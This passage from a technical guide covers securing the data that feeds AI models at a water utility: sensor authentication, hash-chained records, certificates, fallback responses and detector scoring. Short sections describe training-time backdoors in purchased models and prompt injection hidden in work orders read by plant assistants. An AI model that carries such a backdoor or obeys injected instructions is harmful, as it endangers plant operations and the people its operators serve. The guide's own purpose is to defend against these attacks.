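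In 5.18 hours of normal operation, the fingerprint check wrongly rejected 72 of 286,281 readings (0.025%), and the temporal check rejected none. The errors occurred in five of the eleven half-hour periods, with 13 to 16 in each. At about 15 readings a second, each group looks like a single episode lasting about a second, which would mean roughly one false alarm an hour. The researchers think a longer enrolment might reduce these errors.

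They then injected three short spikes, three faults that pushed the reading to its maximum and three that pushed it to zero. They also simulated a sensor with a hidden malicious circuit that stayed inactive for an hour and then made three attacks, each subtracting a constant from the level reading for 71 to 85 seconds. The system raised an alarm every time, but the controller kept using the false readings, and the tank overflowed during the third attack.

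The temporal check made all the detections, so the results provide little evidence about the fingerprint. The system reports 3 when both checks pass, 2 when only the fingerprint fails and 1 when only the temporal check fails. It reported 1 in every fault and attack, so the false readings always passed the fingerprint check, probably because a false but ordinary level produces a pair that is already in memory. The temporal check resembles a rate-of-change limit, which any controller can apply without special hardware, and it would not detect an error that grew slowly enough.

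The test also didn't use a real plant. Oun and colleagues emulated the PUF in software, simulated the tank and its sensor, and ran the controller on a Raspberry Pi. The emulated PUF read the level from the controller's memory over Modbus and wrote its result back the same way, so an intruder on that network could alter both. They suggest putting the PUF on a programmable chip next. Until somebody tests the PUF in a physical sensor, against an attack that the rate limit misses, a utility has no reason to choose it over an ordinary security chip.

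### Signed readings that are false

Authentication establishes which key produced a code, but not whether the reading is correct, as the last two rows of the tank table show. If somebody lifts a gauge off the floor, it still measures the pressure around it correctly but signs a level 40 centimetres too low. A gauge with altered software can also sign a wrong level.

Even so, authentication makes the plausibility checks much stronger. If the two flow meters sign their readings and only the level gauge does not, an intruder on the network can no longer falsify all three readings so that they balance. The separate cumulative sums described earlier then limit the hidden error in the level to about 4 centimetres after an hour. A utility that can afford to replace only some of its instruments should therefore consider replacing the flow meters first, since the float switches and the dipstick already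 check the level independently.

Power grids can use signatures in the same way to protect the meter readings used to determine the state of the grid. Signatures protect these readings only on the network, so their safety inside the meter depends on locks, seals and careful control of who may change the software.

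## Certifying stored and purchased data

A signature protects a level reading of 3.20 metres on its way to the historian, but it is of no use two years later if the historian stored only the number. By then somebody may have exported the value, converted it to a volume, averaged it with neighbouring readings and copied it into a training file. Before a utility builds a baseline or a model from that file, it needs to know where each number came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For purchased data, it must rely on the supplier's statements and the evidence behind them.

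### What a provenance record contains

NSA recommends logging the path that data follow through an AI system. For one day of level readings at the tank, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Pressure gauge, serial number 4471, tank floor | Readings from a gauge that technicians have since replaced |
| Calibration | Certificate 118 of 24 February 2026 | Readings from a gauge overdue for calibration |
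| Firmware and settings | Gauge firmware 2.4; controller range 0 to 5.00 metres | A gauge and a controller set to different ranges |
| Unit and time | Metres; universal time, from the controller's clock | Mixed units, values shifted by two hours |
| Transformations | Conversion to cubic metres with script version 12; 15-minute averages; four gaps filled with the last known value | Filled values that look like measurements |
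| Approval | Process engineer, 2 April 2026, "normal operation" | The person to ask about a wrong label |

The record needs the same protection as the readings. The NSA warns that an attacker can do harm by changing metadata, the information that describes the data. If an intruder changes the recorded unit from cubic metres an hour to litres a second, a stored flow of 90 stays the same, but the training software converts it to 324 cubic metres an hour.

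A report on data supply chains from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2021) extends the list to the training itself. It calls for protecting the raw data, the exact preprocessing and the test results, as well as the model's architecture and settings, the random seeds, and the initial and final parameters. Anyone with this information can repeat the training and compare the results.

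Repeating the training can take a lot of computing. ETSI accepts spot checks, which need less, but cautions that a strong attacker will probably get past them. If an attacker has altered one of 1,000 training steps and the utility repeats ten at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the altered one. The tank's PCA detector trains so quickly that the utility can repeat the whole training at every check.

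### A hash chain for the tank's historian

The standard protection for stored data, as ETSI describes it, is to compute a hash of the data and sign the hash. To check the data later, someone verifies the signature, computes the hash again and compares the two. A hash chain applies this to a record that keeps growing, because each hash also covers the previous one:

h(k) = H(h(k−1) ‖ e(k))

Here e(k) is the new entry, h(k−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the hash function, as in HMAC.

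A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds 13 times the level in centimetres and keeps the last three digits. The tank's level is rising by 30 centimetres an hour, and the historian stores a value every 5 centimetres.

| Time | Level | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 3.20 m | 7 × 0 + 13 × 320 = 4,160 | 160 |
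| 14:10 | 3.25 m | 7 × 160 + 13 × 325 = 5,345 | 345 |
| 14:20 | 3.30 m | 7 × 345 + 13 × 330 = 6,705 | 705 |

The utility signs the last code, 705, and keeps a copy on another machine. Suppose an intruder then changes the 14:10 level from 3.25 to 2.85 metres. The code for that entry should now be 825, which doesn't match the stored 345. If the intruder replaces 345 with 825, the code for the 14:20 entry is wrong too, because it should now be 065. If the intruder also corrects that code, the three entries are consistent again, but the last code is now 065, which doesn't match the signed 705.

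Swapping the 14:10 and 14:20 levels also changes the final code, to 095. A chain can therefore detect the kind of reordered training data that passed the physical checks of Nijsse and colleagues, provided it was reordered after signing.

Someone can easily alter the levels without changing the toy code. For example, lowering the 14:10 level by 1 centimetre and raising the 14:20 level by 7 gives 705 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair of changes for SHA-256.

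An append-only log is a database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A correction goes in as a new entry that refers to the old one, so an investigator can see both. NSA recognises that owners may still need to delete old material. The utility can delete old readings without breaking the chain if it keeps the codes, because checking the 14:20 entry requires the code 345 but not the level of 3.25 metres.

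The NSA wants a log in which no single party can change data undetected, so the historian's administrator should not control both the signing key and the only copy of the signed hash. An intruder can rewrite any entry made since the last signature, so signing once a day leaves up to a day of readings exposed. The utility also needs a backup, because a hash can show that somebody changed the 3.25 but can't restore it.

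For large datasets, ETSI suggests hash trees. Software hashes each reading, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the utility signs. A year of one-minute readings contains 525,600 values, but checking one of them against the signed hash requires only about 20 other hashes. These records may have to serve as evidence for decades, so it makes sense to follow the NSA's advice and use signatures that resist quantum computers.

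### Certificates an operator can ask for

A hash chain can show that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been wrong from the start. The utility needs other documents for evidence about the instrument or the supplier.

| Document | Who attests | Evidence behind it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration certificate | An authorised signatory at the laboratory | Comparison with a more accurate standard | On a date the utility sets, or after a repair |
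| Dataset statement | The organisation that compiled the data | Hashes, list of sources, results of filtering tests | With a new version or a report of poisoning |
| Statement about a pretrained model | The developer | Hashes of the model files, record of training data, test results | With a model update or a report of poisoning |
| Contract for a weather or demand feed | The supplier | Change notices, record of past accuracy | At the end of the contract; accuracy figures lapse when the supplier changes its model |
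| Price notice | The power exchange | The exchange's own published result | At the end of the delivery period |
| Security audit | An independent auditor | Tests and records from the audit dates | At the next audit or after a major change |

### Calibration certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019) lists what a calibration certificate must contain, including the instrument's identity, the method, the dates, the results with their uncertainty, and the name and signature of the person who authorises the results.

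If the laboratory repaired or adjusted the instrument, the certificate must give results from before and after the work. The later results apply to future readings, while the earlier ones help the utility judge the readings already in its historian. If the tank's gauge was reading 4 centimetres low when it arrived at the laboratory, many of the levels stored since the previous calibration are probably too low.

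Most calibration certificates have no expiry date. NIST lets laboratories recommend an interval only if the law requires one or the customer requests it. NIST's *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010) says the right interval depends on the accuracy needed, any contract or regulation, the instrument's stability, and its surroundings. Laboratories can choose a first interval from records of how an instrument changes over time, then refine it using measurements taken before each adjustment. If the tank's gauge drifts by 2 centimetres a year and the utility can tolerate an error of 3 centimetres, a yearly calibration leaves a reasonable margin.

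The certificate covers only the instrument the laboratory tested. It doesn't cover the controller's range setting, or a zero point that a technician later sets with 0.40 metres of water still in the tank.

PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, has helped develop the digital calibration certificate, which is machine-readable. According to PTB's *Digital Calibration Certificate (DCC)*, calibration curves can pass directly from the file into other software. At the tank, this could prevent a mismatch between the gauge's range and the controller's setting, because nobody would have to type the range in. But a forged certificate could change the setting just as easily, so the software must check the signature before it uses the values.

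Some of these certificates have no signature to check. PTB's *The DCC Wiki* lists the signature as an optional field. The software installed on the instrument is also optional, though the utility needs it recorded for its provenance record. The utility should ask for both when it orders a calibration. The format can also link a certificate to the one it replaces, so that certificates form their own chain.

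A machine-readable certificate can still contain implausible data. One sample in PTB's wiki gives a date of receipt more than six weeks after the calibration ended. Software that imports certificates should therefore check that the dates are in a plausible order and that the serial number matches the installed gauge.

A receiver may also want to confirm that the laboratory is accredited. *Calibration certificates and national emblems*, from the German accreditation body DAkkS, describes a digital accreditation symbol for this purpose, which DAkkS protects with a cryptographic seal. But digital certificates are still new in many places. The programme of the *6th international DCC-Conference* (2026) includes a preliminary application from Indonesia and a prototype certificate for a clamp meter. A small water utility will probably still receive a PDF and have to copy the values by hand.

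### Datasets and pretrained models

Suppose the utility buys a model that predicts pump failures, trained on data from other plants. It can't inspect those data, so it depends on what the supplier tells it. NSA suggests that buyers require formal certification that the dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the assurance this gives, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully sign the certification.

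NSA ideally wants suppliers to describe how they filter their data and provide test results, and buyers to review these claims before accepting a model. It doesn't prescribe a filtering method because research on filtering is still developing. The buyer should also compare the hash of each downloaded file with the published one, discard files that don't match, and sign the dataset as received. The buyer can then use the signature to check whether the dataset has changed since it arrived, even if the supplier's records are poor.

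ETSI's security standard for AI systems, published in December 2025, requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share and to document how they obtained public training data. The documentation should give at least the source and the date of collection. Developers tend to discover poisoning only after training, if at all, and these details let them check whether their own data contains the poisoned material.

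The ETSI standard also places duties on the organisation that uses a model. If the model is poorly documented, the organisation must justify its choice in writing, for instance by showing that no other supplier exists, and must assess the risks and add safeguards. It must also rerun evaluations on released models it intends to use. This is probably the most useful requirement for the utility because it doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. The utility can test the pump model on its own record of past failures.

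Such a test can still miss a backdoor, which ETSI describes as a pattern planted during training that triggers an unexpected output when it appears in an input. If the utility's test data don't contain the pattern, the model can score well and still fail when an attacker supplies the pattern.

Suppliers can also report the quality of their data in figures. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches data quality metrics framework standard*, a new technical report defines 18 metrics and how to calculate them. The metrics are meant to help organisations judge whether data are complete, accurate and representative enough for their purpose. A buyer who has the dataset can recalculate at least some of these figures, so they are more useful than a general promise of quality.

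### Weather, price and demand feeds

How much a supplier can certify depends on the feed. The power exchange sets the day-ahead electricity price, so a price verified to come from the exchange is correct. A weather observation verified to come from a genuine station can still be wrong if the station's thermometer is faulty. Nobody can certify in advance that a demand forecast is correct, but the supplier can document how it made the forecast and how accurate its earlier ones were.

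The utility can check that accuracy itself because it measures the outflow. If the contract requires an average error below 10% and the utility finds 18% over the past month, the firm should have to explain the difference. The contract should also specify the unit and time zone of every delivery, and require a signature on each file and advance notice of any change to the firm's format or model. With enough notice, the utility could have adjusted its conversion before the forecast switched to litres a second.

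CISA recommends contracts that require equipment vendors to give details of any AI in their products, including a list of software components and where they host the models. Vendors should also report signs that their AI can give improper advice. These terms would suit the forecasting firm too. CISA asks operators to regularly audit the security of AI systems or to obtain proof that the vendor does. An audit describes the supplier only as it was at the time, so a report from before a major software change is out of date even if the next audit isn't due for months.

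The forecasting firm buys its weather data from a supplier that has no contract with the utility. The utility can require the firm to impose the same conditions on its own suppliers, but it has little chance of checking whether they comply. Fraunhofer ISST's *Levels of Assurance for Data Trustworthiness* proposes graded levels of assurance for data that organisations share. With such a scale, the utility could demand more evidence for a demand forecast, where an error can leave the tank low before the evening peak, than for a price feed that mainly affects its electricity bill.

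### Which kinds of contamination provenance prevents

Provenance records stop some kinds of contamination and have no effect on others.

| How contamination gets in | What provenance does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters readings after signing | Prevents their use | A hash check before every training run |
| An intruder substitutes another file | Prevents its use | A signed list of approved versions |
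| Staff merge exports in different units or time zones | Prevents the error or makes it traceable | Software that compares the unit and time fields |
| Staff label an attack period as normal | Makes the error traceable | A record of who approved the label and which models used the data |
| The gauge reports a false level | Neither prevents nor reveals it | An independent measurement, such as a dipstick reading |

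A signature alone doesn't prevent substitution. Suppose the approved training file is version 7, and an intruder replaces it with version 5, which the utility withdrew because it contained a leak. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so the training software will reject it only if the software also checks a signed list that names version 7 as current.

Merging data can cause a similar problem without an intruder. One export may give the inflow in cubic metres an hour and another in litres a second, each with a valid signature. If the merging software compares the unit fields, it can convert the values or refuse the merge. If an exporter left the field empty and the software doesn't require it, the merge goes ahead, but the record still shows which rows came from which export. ETSI considers data processing the stage with the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, whether deliberate or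 accidental, so the programs that clean and merge data deserve particularly strict checks.

If an engineer labels an attack period as normal, signing the file only preserves the wrong label. Once somebody discovers the attack, the utility can use the record to identify the baselines and models built with data from that period. It can then rebuild them and leave the others in service.

A false reading at the source leaves nothing unusual in the record. If a dipstick later shows that the gauge is 0.40 metres off, the calibration dates limit how far back the error may go, but they don't show when it began. Provenance can help indirectly. ETSI describes a method that groups data by source, compares the groups and discards any source that looks anomalous. If the tank's history is grouped by gauge serial number, it might show that the level rises less per cubic metre of net inflow with one gauge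 than with its replacement, which points to a wrong range setting. The comparison would miss a constant offset, and an operator should still decide what to discard.

It is unknown how well tracking provenance prevents contamination in practice. NSA and ETSI both recommend it, but neither measures its effect. Ozbek and colleagues measured how much contaminated data harm a detector, but not whether better records would have kept such data out. As of 2021, ETSI had found no published case of a compromised data supply chain causing substantial real-world damage, although it noted that such attacks are hard to detect.

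The benefit of hashes and signatures therefore depends on how contamination usually enters a plant's data. At a small utility, faulty gauges and wrong labels are probably more common than intruders who rewrite the historian. If so, hashes and signatures will prevent only a small part of the contamination and will mainly make the clean-up faster.

### Manuals, logs and work orders

Language-model assistants can answer staff questions from manuals, operating logs and work orders. CISA says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information. It also warns of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads.

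Text has no physical baseline, since no equation connects one sentence in a log with the next. An instruction to fill the tank to 4.95 metres, only 5 centimetres below the overflow pipe, reads as naturally as one to fill it to 4.70 metres. The utility therefore has to rely more on controlling which documents the assistant can read.

A sensible arrangement is a library of approved documents. An engineer checks that each manual comes from the manufacturer and matches the installed equipment, then signs it. When technicians replace a gauge, the engineer removes its manual so the assistant can't quote the old gauge's range by mistake. Work orders enter the library under their authors' logins. Access to the library also needs limits, because engineering documents such as logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers, according to CISA.

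Text the assistant writes should be labeled as its own. CISA wants logs to distinguish an AI system's identity from those of people and machines. If the assistant adds a summary to the maintenance log, the label lets the utility exclude that summary from the library, so the assistant can't later use a detail it fabricated as a source. ETSI says that AI systems should have only the permissions they need and that developers should log changes to a model's standing instructions. At the tank, the assistant needs to read documents but not to change pump settings.

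NSA suggests relying on agreement between many sites for data collected from the web. This is rarely possible in a plant, where a gauge has only one manual. But the utility can check numbers in the text against its engineering records. Simple software could flag any work order that gives a filling level above the approved 4.70 metres.

These controls still leave gaps. A signature on a work order shows whose account submitted it, but an intruder with that person's password can add instructions meant for the assistant. A genuine manual can contain errors, and the assistant can misread a correct document. An operator can check an answer if the assistant cites the page it came from, but an operator who reads only that page will miss a warning on the next one.

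## Acting on a failed check

When a check rejects a level reading, the tank's pump stays on its last command and the town goes on drawing water. At night, with 120 cubic metres an hour coming in and 20 going out, a tank at 3.20 metres would overflow in 1 hour 48 minutes. With the pump off at the evening peak, the same tank would fall to its lower limit of 1.00 metre in 88 minutes. Rejecting bad data alone therefore does not keep a process safe if it can't pause. The plant also needs a fallback for when it can't trust a model's input. CISA asks operators to make sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations.

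### Six possible responses

| Response | At the tank | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and continue | The model uses the reading and the operator sees a warning | An error would do little harm | The model acts at once on a badly wrong level |
| Hold the last good value | The model works with 3.20 metres for a few minutes | The level can hardly change in that time | Nobody limits the time |
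| Substitute an estimate | Last good level, plus inflow, minus outflow | Both flow meters pass their own checks | The same fault or intruder affects the flow meters |
| Withdraw the model | Float switches start and stop the pump | Conventional control works without the doubtful reading | It relies on the same gauge |
| Hand over to an operator | Somebody reads the dipstick and runs the pump by hand | The operator can get there before the level reaches a limit | The operator is far away or out of practice |
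| Shut down | The pump stops | The tank is nearly full | The tank is nearly empty |

A plant can use several of these in turn. It might hold a value for a few minutes, then switch to an estimate, then withdraw the model. If the model only advises, the software should withhold the advice and show the reason. Otherwise an operator might follow a pump schedule based on a held value, since it looks like any other.

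### How long a held level stays usable

The true level moves away from a held value at a rate that depends on the net inflow:

usable time = allowed error × floor area ÷ net inflow

When the level is falling, the formula uses the size of the net outflow. Suppose the planning model can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres, or 10 cubic metres of water.

| Situation | Net inflow (cubic metres an hour) | Change in level per minute | Held value usable for |
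|---|---|---|---|
| Night, pump at full speed | +100 | 1.7 cm | 6 minutes |
| Daytime, 90 in and 60 out | +30 | 0.5 cm | 20 minutes |
| Pump off, 60 out | −60 | 1.0 cm | 10 minutes |
| Pump off, evening peak | −150 | 2.5 cm | 4 minutes |

The time a value can be held is counted from the last reading that was certainly good, not from the alarm. If the gauge freezes, the cumulative sum described earlier raises an alarm after 3 minutes in the first situation and 11 in the second. The held value can then be used for only 3 more minutes in the first situation and 9 in the second.

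The system's behaviour when its time limit for using a substitute value expires is just as important. On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending false spikes in angle-of-attack data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, explains that the flight computers normally averaged two of the three sensor values. If either deviated too far from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well unless a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers then treated the new spike as valid data, FlightGlobal reported, and pushed the nose down. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt.

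The ATSB knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. At the tank, the next response should start when the holding time ends. The software should accept the live reading again only after the reading has passed every check for some time.

An estimate from the flow meters stays usable much longer than a held value. If the inflow meter reads 1% high at 120 cubic metres an hour, the error in the estimated level grows by 1.2 centimetres an hour and reaches 10 centimetres after about eight hours. The provenance record should list estimates and held values, just as it lists filled gaps.

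### A decision table for the tank

An implausible reading with a valid message authentication code (MAC) probably comes from a faulty instrument or a real event such as a burst main. A plausible reading that fails authentication may come from a careful intruder, but an expired certificate is a more common cause. If a reading fails both checks, manipulation is more likely, but a broken gateway could also be the cause.

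| Failed check | Reading | Consequence | Time available | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Level frozen at 4.60 metres at night, pump at full speed | Overflow | 24 minutes | Stop the pump, then measure with a dipstick |
| Plausibility | Level jumps from 3.20 to 2.80 metres, with 90 coming in and 60 going out | Overflow | 6 hours | Estimate the level from the flows; send a technician |
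| Plausibility | Outflow jumps to 400 with the tank at 3.20 metres | Empty tank, flooded street | 40 minutes | Keep the reading and alert the operator at once |
| Authentication | Level from a known gauge whose certificate expired last week | Probably none | Days | Flag, continue and renew the certificate |
| Authentication | Level of 3.20 metres with a wrong MAC | Overflow or shortage | 88 minutes at the evening peak | Ignore the message, estimate from authenticated flows, call security staff |
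| Authentication | Demand forecast with an invalid signature | Tank low before the evening peak | 6 hours | Use yesterday's forecast and telephone the firm |
| Both | Level and both flows | Overflow or shortage | 88 minutes at the evening peak | Withdraw the model, use the float switches, cut remote access, send an operator |

Stopping the pump is the right response in the first row because a tank at 4.60 metres holds 360 cubic metres above its lower limit, enough for 18 hours at night-time demand. At 1.20 metres during the evening peak, stopping the pump would bring the tank to its lower limit in eight minutes. The software therefore needs a rough estimate of the tank's level to choose a safe response, even when the gauge is no longer considered reliable. The last good level and the float switches are usually enough to make that estimate.

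### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved an automatic function that acted on one bad sensor and left the pilots to correct it. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and was not a learned model. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), the MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and further forward. Near a stall and in some tight turns, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrected the feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.

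The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. However, MCAS reset when they released the switches and could push the nose down again five seconds later. This could repeat for as long as the sensor read too high.

In October 2018, an engineer replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees, probably because of an earlier repair. An installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer didn't record the measured values, and the investigators could not establish whether he had done the test properly.

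On the next flight, the crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, which stopped the nose-down movements, and flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. The captain reported disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the uncommanded stabilizer movement or the use of the switches. Maintenance staff in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft.

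The aircraft took off again on 29 October as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps, and the captain kept trimming the nose back up through more than 20 activations in about five minutes. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining that the aircraft needed repeated nose-up trim. The first officer trimmed too little, and the flight recording ended one minute after he took over. All 189 people on board died.

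On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four MCAS activations caused by false data from the left sensor. The US NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Ethiopia's final report did not include the NTSB's evidence.

KNKT lists the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. Another was the assumption during certification that pilots would respond correctly and in time. A third was the lack of an alert for disagreeing sensors. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

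The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020, with these changes:

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | The software compares both; if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight |
| MCAS reset when a pilot released the trim switch | One activation per high-angle event; MCAS resets only after the angle has fallen well below the activation threshold |
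| Repeated commands could add up | A limit on total stabilizer movement leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |
| The disagreement alert needed an optional display | Every MAX shows the alert if the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds |

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The limit applies only when both values are marked as valid. If the electronics detect a broken circuit, they mark that sensor's value as invalid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure could cause only one MCAS command. The tank's gauge can fail in the same two ways, obviously through a cut cable or less obviously through a wrong zero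 point.

Disabling MCAS is an acceptable response because the aircraft rarely flies in conditions where MCAS matters. A water utility can also compare two sensors, but it needs a different fallback because it can't as easily switch off its pump for the rest of the day.

Boeing has since developed an enhanced system that provides a third source of angle data. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, five software monitors track the two physical sensors, and the system automatically stops using a faulty one. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) lists it among the systems tested on the largest MAX. Choi (2026), in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, reports that it will become standard on new MAX aircraft once regulators certify the 737-10. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), US law also prohibits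 any MAX from flying more than three years after that certification unless its design includes such a system or an equivalent, along with a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

The case confirms that better reasoning does not protect a learned model against a false input, since even a perfectly trained model could not have detected the error from that single angle. The case does not show how often learned models fail or how they respond to bad data. Engineers could work out in advance what MCAS would do at any given angle. That is much harder for a learned model with many inputs, so a fixed limit on its commands, like the one in the redesign, is even more useful.

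### How the responses themselves fail

Using a single threshold to withdraw and restore a model can make control switch back and forth. Suppose the software withdraws the tank's model when two level gauges differ by more than 5 centimetres. If the difference hovers between 4.9 and 5.1 centimetres, control could switch between the model and the fallback every minute, starting and stopping the pump each time. The remedy is a stricter condition for restoring the model than for withdrawing it, such as a difference below 3 centimetres for a full hour, followed by an operator's approval.

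CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. On flight 610, the first officer took about four minutes to find the right checklist after the captain first called for steps that pilots are supposed to know by heart. A utility can run the tank without the model for one shift a month, using a written procedure, so that every operator practices several times a year.

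However, practice doesn't make an operator arrive sooner. If the tank's operator lives half an hour away, a handover can't prevent an overflow due in 18 minutes, so the float switch has to stop the pump by itself. Similarly, the FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out a procedure.

A fallback may depend on the same bad sensor as the model. Before the utility had a planning model, its controller might have used the level gauge to start the pump at 1.50 metres and stop it at 4.70. Returning to that program would not help if the gauge reads 0.40 metres low. Two extra float switches, at 2.00 and 4.00 metres, could control the pump instead, leaving the switches at 0.80 and 4.80 as protection. The utility would pay for more daytime electricity, but the fallback would not need the gauge, the network or the forecast.

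People can also mistake a repeat of the same data for a second opinion. The first officer of flight 610 asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. KNKT points out that the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer gave the crew no new information. The input inventory should therefore list the source and path of every input to both the model and the fallback.

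An attacker can also exploit the checks. An intruder who cannot forge a MAC can still make the check fail by changing a single digit in each message. If every failed check stopped the pump, the intruder could cut off the town's water without knowing anything about the process. The water level in the tank would fall from 3.20 metres to its lower limit in 2 hours 45 minutes at an average demand of 80 cubic metres an hour. The remedy is for a failed check to disconnect the model and leave the pump running on the float switches, so that only a switch that responds to the water itself can stop it.

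The fallback has to be at least as hard to tamper with as the model's inputs, or an intruder could trigger it on purpose. That is a good reason to wire the float switches directly to the pump's control circuit, in a locked cabinet. Security staff should also get involved when checks fail repeatedly, because operators who see the same alarm every night may start to override it.

### Logging, overriding and restoring

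For every failed check, the log should record the reading as received, its original timestamp, the check, its score and threshold, and the baseline version. It should also record the response, any value the software substituted, the command the model proposed, and the command the pump received. An investigator can compare the two commands to tell whether the fallback took effect.

The software should record failed checks in the maintenance log itself. The Lion Air captain didn't mention in his report that he had used the cutout switches, and he returned them to normal after landing, which removed the remaining clue for the maintenance staff. In the redesigned aircraft, disabling MCAS automatically creates a maintenance record. An operator's notes are still useful for what sensors can't record, such as a smell or an unusual noise from a pump.

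Turning the model off should be easier than turning it back on:

| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Any operator on duty | None; the reason can follow later |
| Accept a reading that failed a check | Shift supervisor | An independent measurement, a written reason and an expiry time |
| Restore the model | Process engineer, plus security staff if manipulation is possible | Known cause, completed repair and a period of passed checks |
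| Bypass the float switch at 4.80 metres | Two people at the tank | Only during repairs, with one of them watching the level |

An override also has to last. The pilots' trim switches stopped the original MCAS only temporarily, while the cutout switches kept it off. At the tank, a "stop" command does little good if the model can reverse it at its next 15-minute update, so the model should stay off until somebody restores it. CISA advises operators to use their vendor contracts to secure control over AI features, including the conditions for disabling them.

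The utility should test the model before returning the pumps to its control. On the flight before the accident, the captain briefly turned the cutout switches back on, saw the nose drop and turned them off again. The utility can run a safer test by displaying the model's pump schedule for a day while the float switches stay in control. The model's recent history may still contain held or estimated levels, so the engineer should replace these with corrected values or wait until they are too old for the model to use.

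## Testing whether the checks work

A supplier offering the utility a detector will probably quote a score, such as an F1 of 0.92 on SWaT. This is weak evidence that the detector will work at the tank, because some common scoring methods give high scores to detectors that are no better than chance, and many detectors do worse at plants other than the one their developers used. Whoever accepts or rejects the installation has to know how to interpret the score, and then has to test the checks at the plant itself.

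### Point adjustment

Suppose the tank sends ten readings, a minute apart, and an intruder falsifies the fourth to the ninth. The detector flags the second reading, which is true, and the eighth, which is false. It has found one of the six false readings, and one of its two alarms is wrong, so its F1 score is 0.25.

Many researchers apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate the score. If the detector flagged any reading during an attack, they count every reading in that attack as flagged. The detector above then gets credit for all six false readings, and its F1 rises to 0.92.

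The argument for the rule is that an operator who gets one alarm can examine the whole episode. But the alarm may come too late to help, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows that point-adjusted recall is the same whether the alarm comes early or later. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter variants of the rule. Where one warning per attack is enough, it recommends a composite score that combines the share of attacks detected with the unadjusted precision.

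| Scoring rule for the ten readings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading counts separately | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Point adjustment | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Adjustment only if an alarm comes within the attack's first three readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjustment only if the detector flags at least 20% of the attack | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Composite score | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

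*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment. Long attacks make this easy: SWaT's ten-hour attack contains more than 30,000 readings, so a detector that flags 1% of readings at random is practically certain to flag at least one of them and get credit for all of them.

Researchers have since proposed several replacements for point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them by comparing random detectors with the best of six real ones, though not on data from industrial plants. With every replacement, a single random run came within 10% of the best real score on at most 11% of the 250 recordings in the main collection. The best of 41 random runs did so on 60% of the recordings when scored by AUC, the measure Shi and colleagues used in their tests of baseline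 updates, but on only 8% when scored by the area under the precision-recall curve.

The difference arises because a random detector's AUC varies widely around 0.5 when a recording has only one short anomaly, so the best of many runs looks good by chance. The detector's precision stays close to the share of readings that are anomalous, so choosing the best run raises it very little. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs the supplier made and whether the quoted score is the best of them.

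### Other ways to inflate a score

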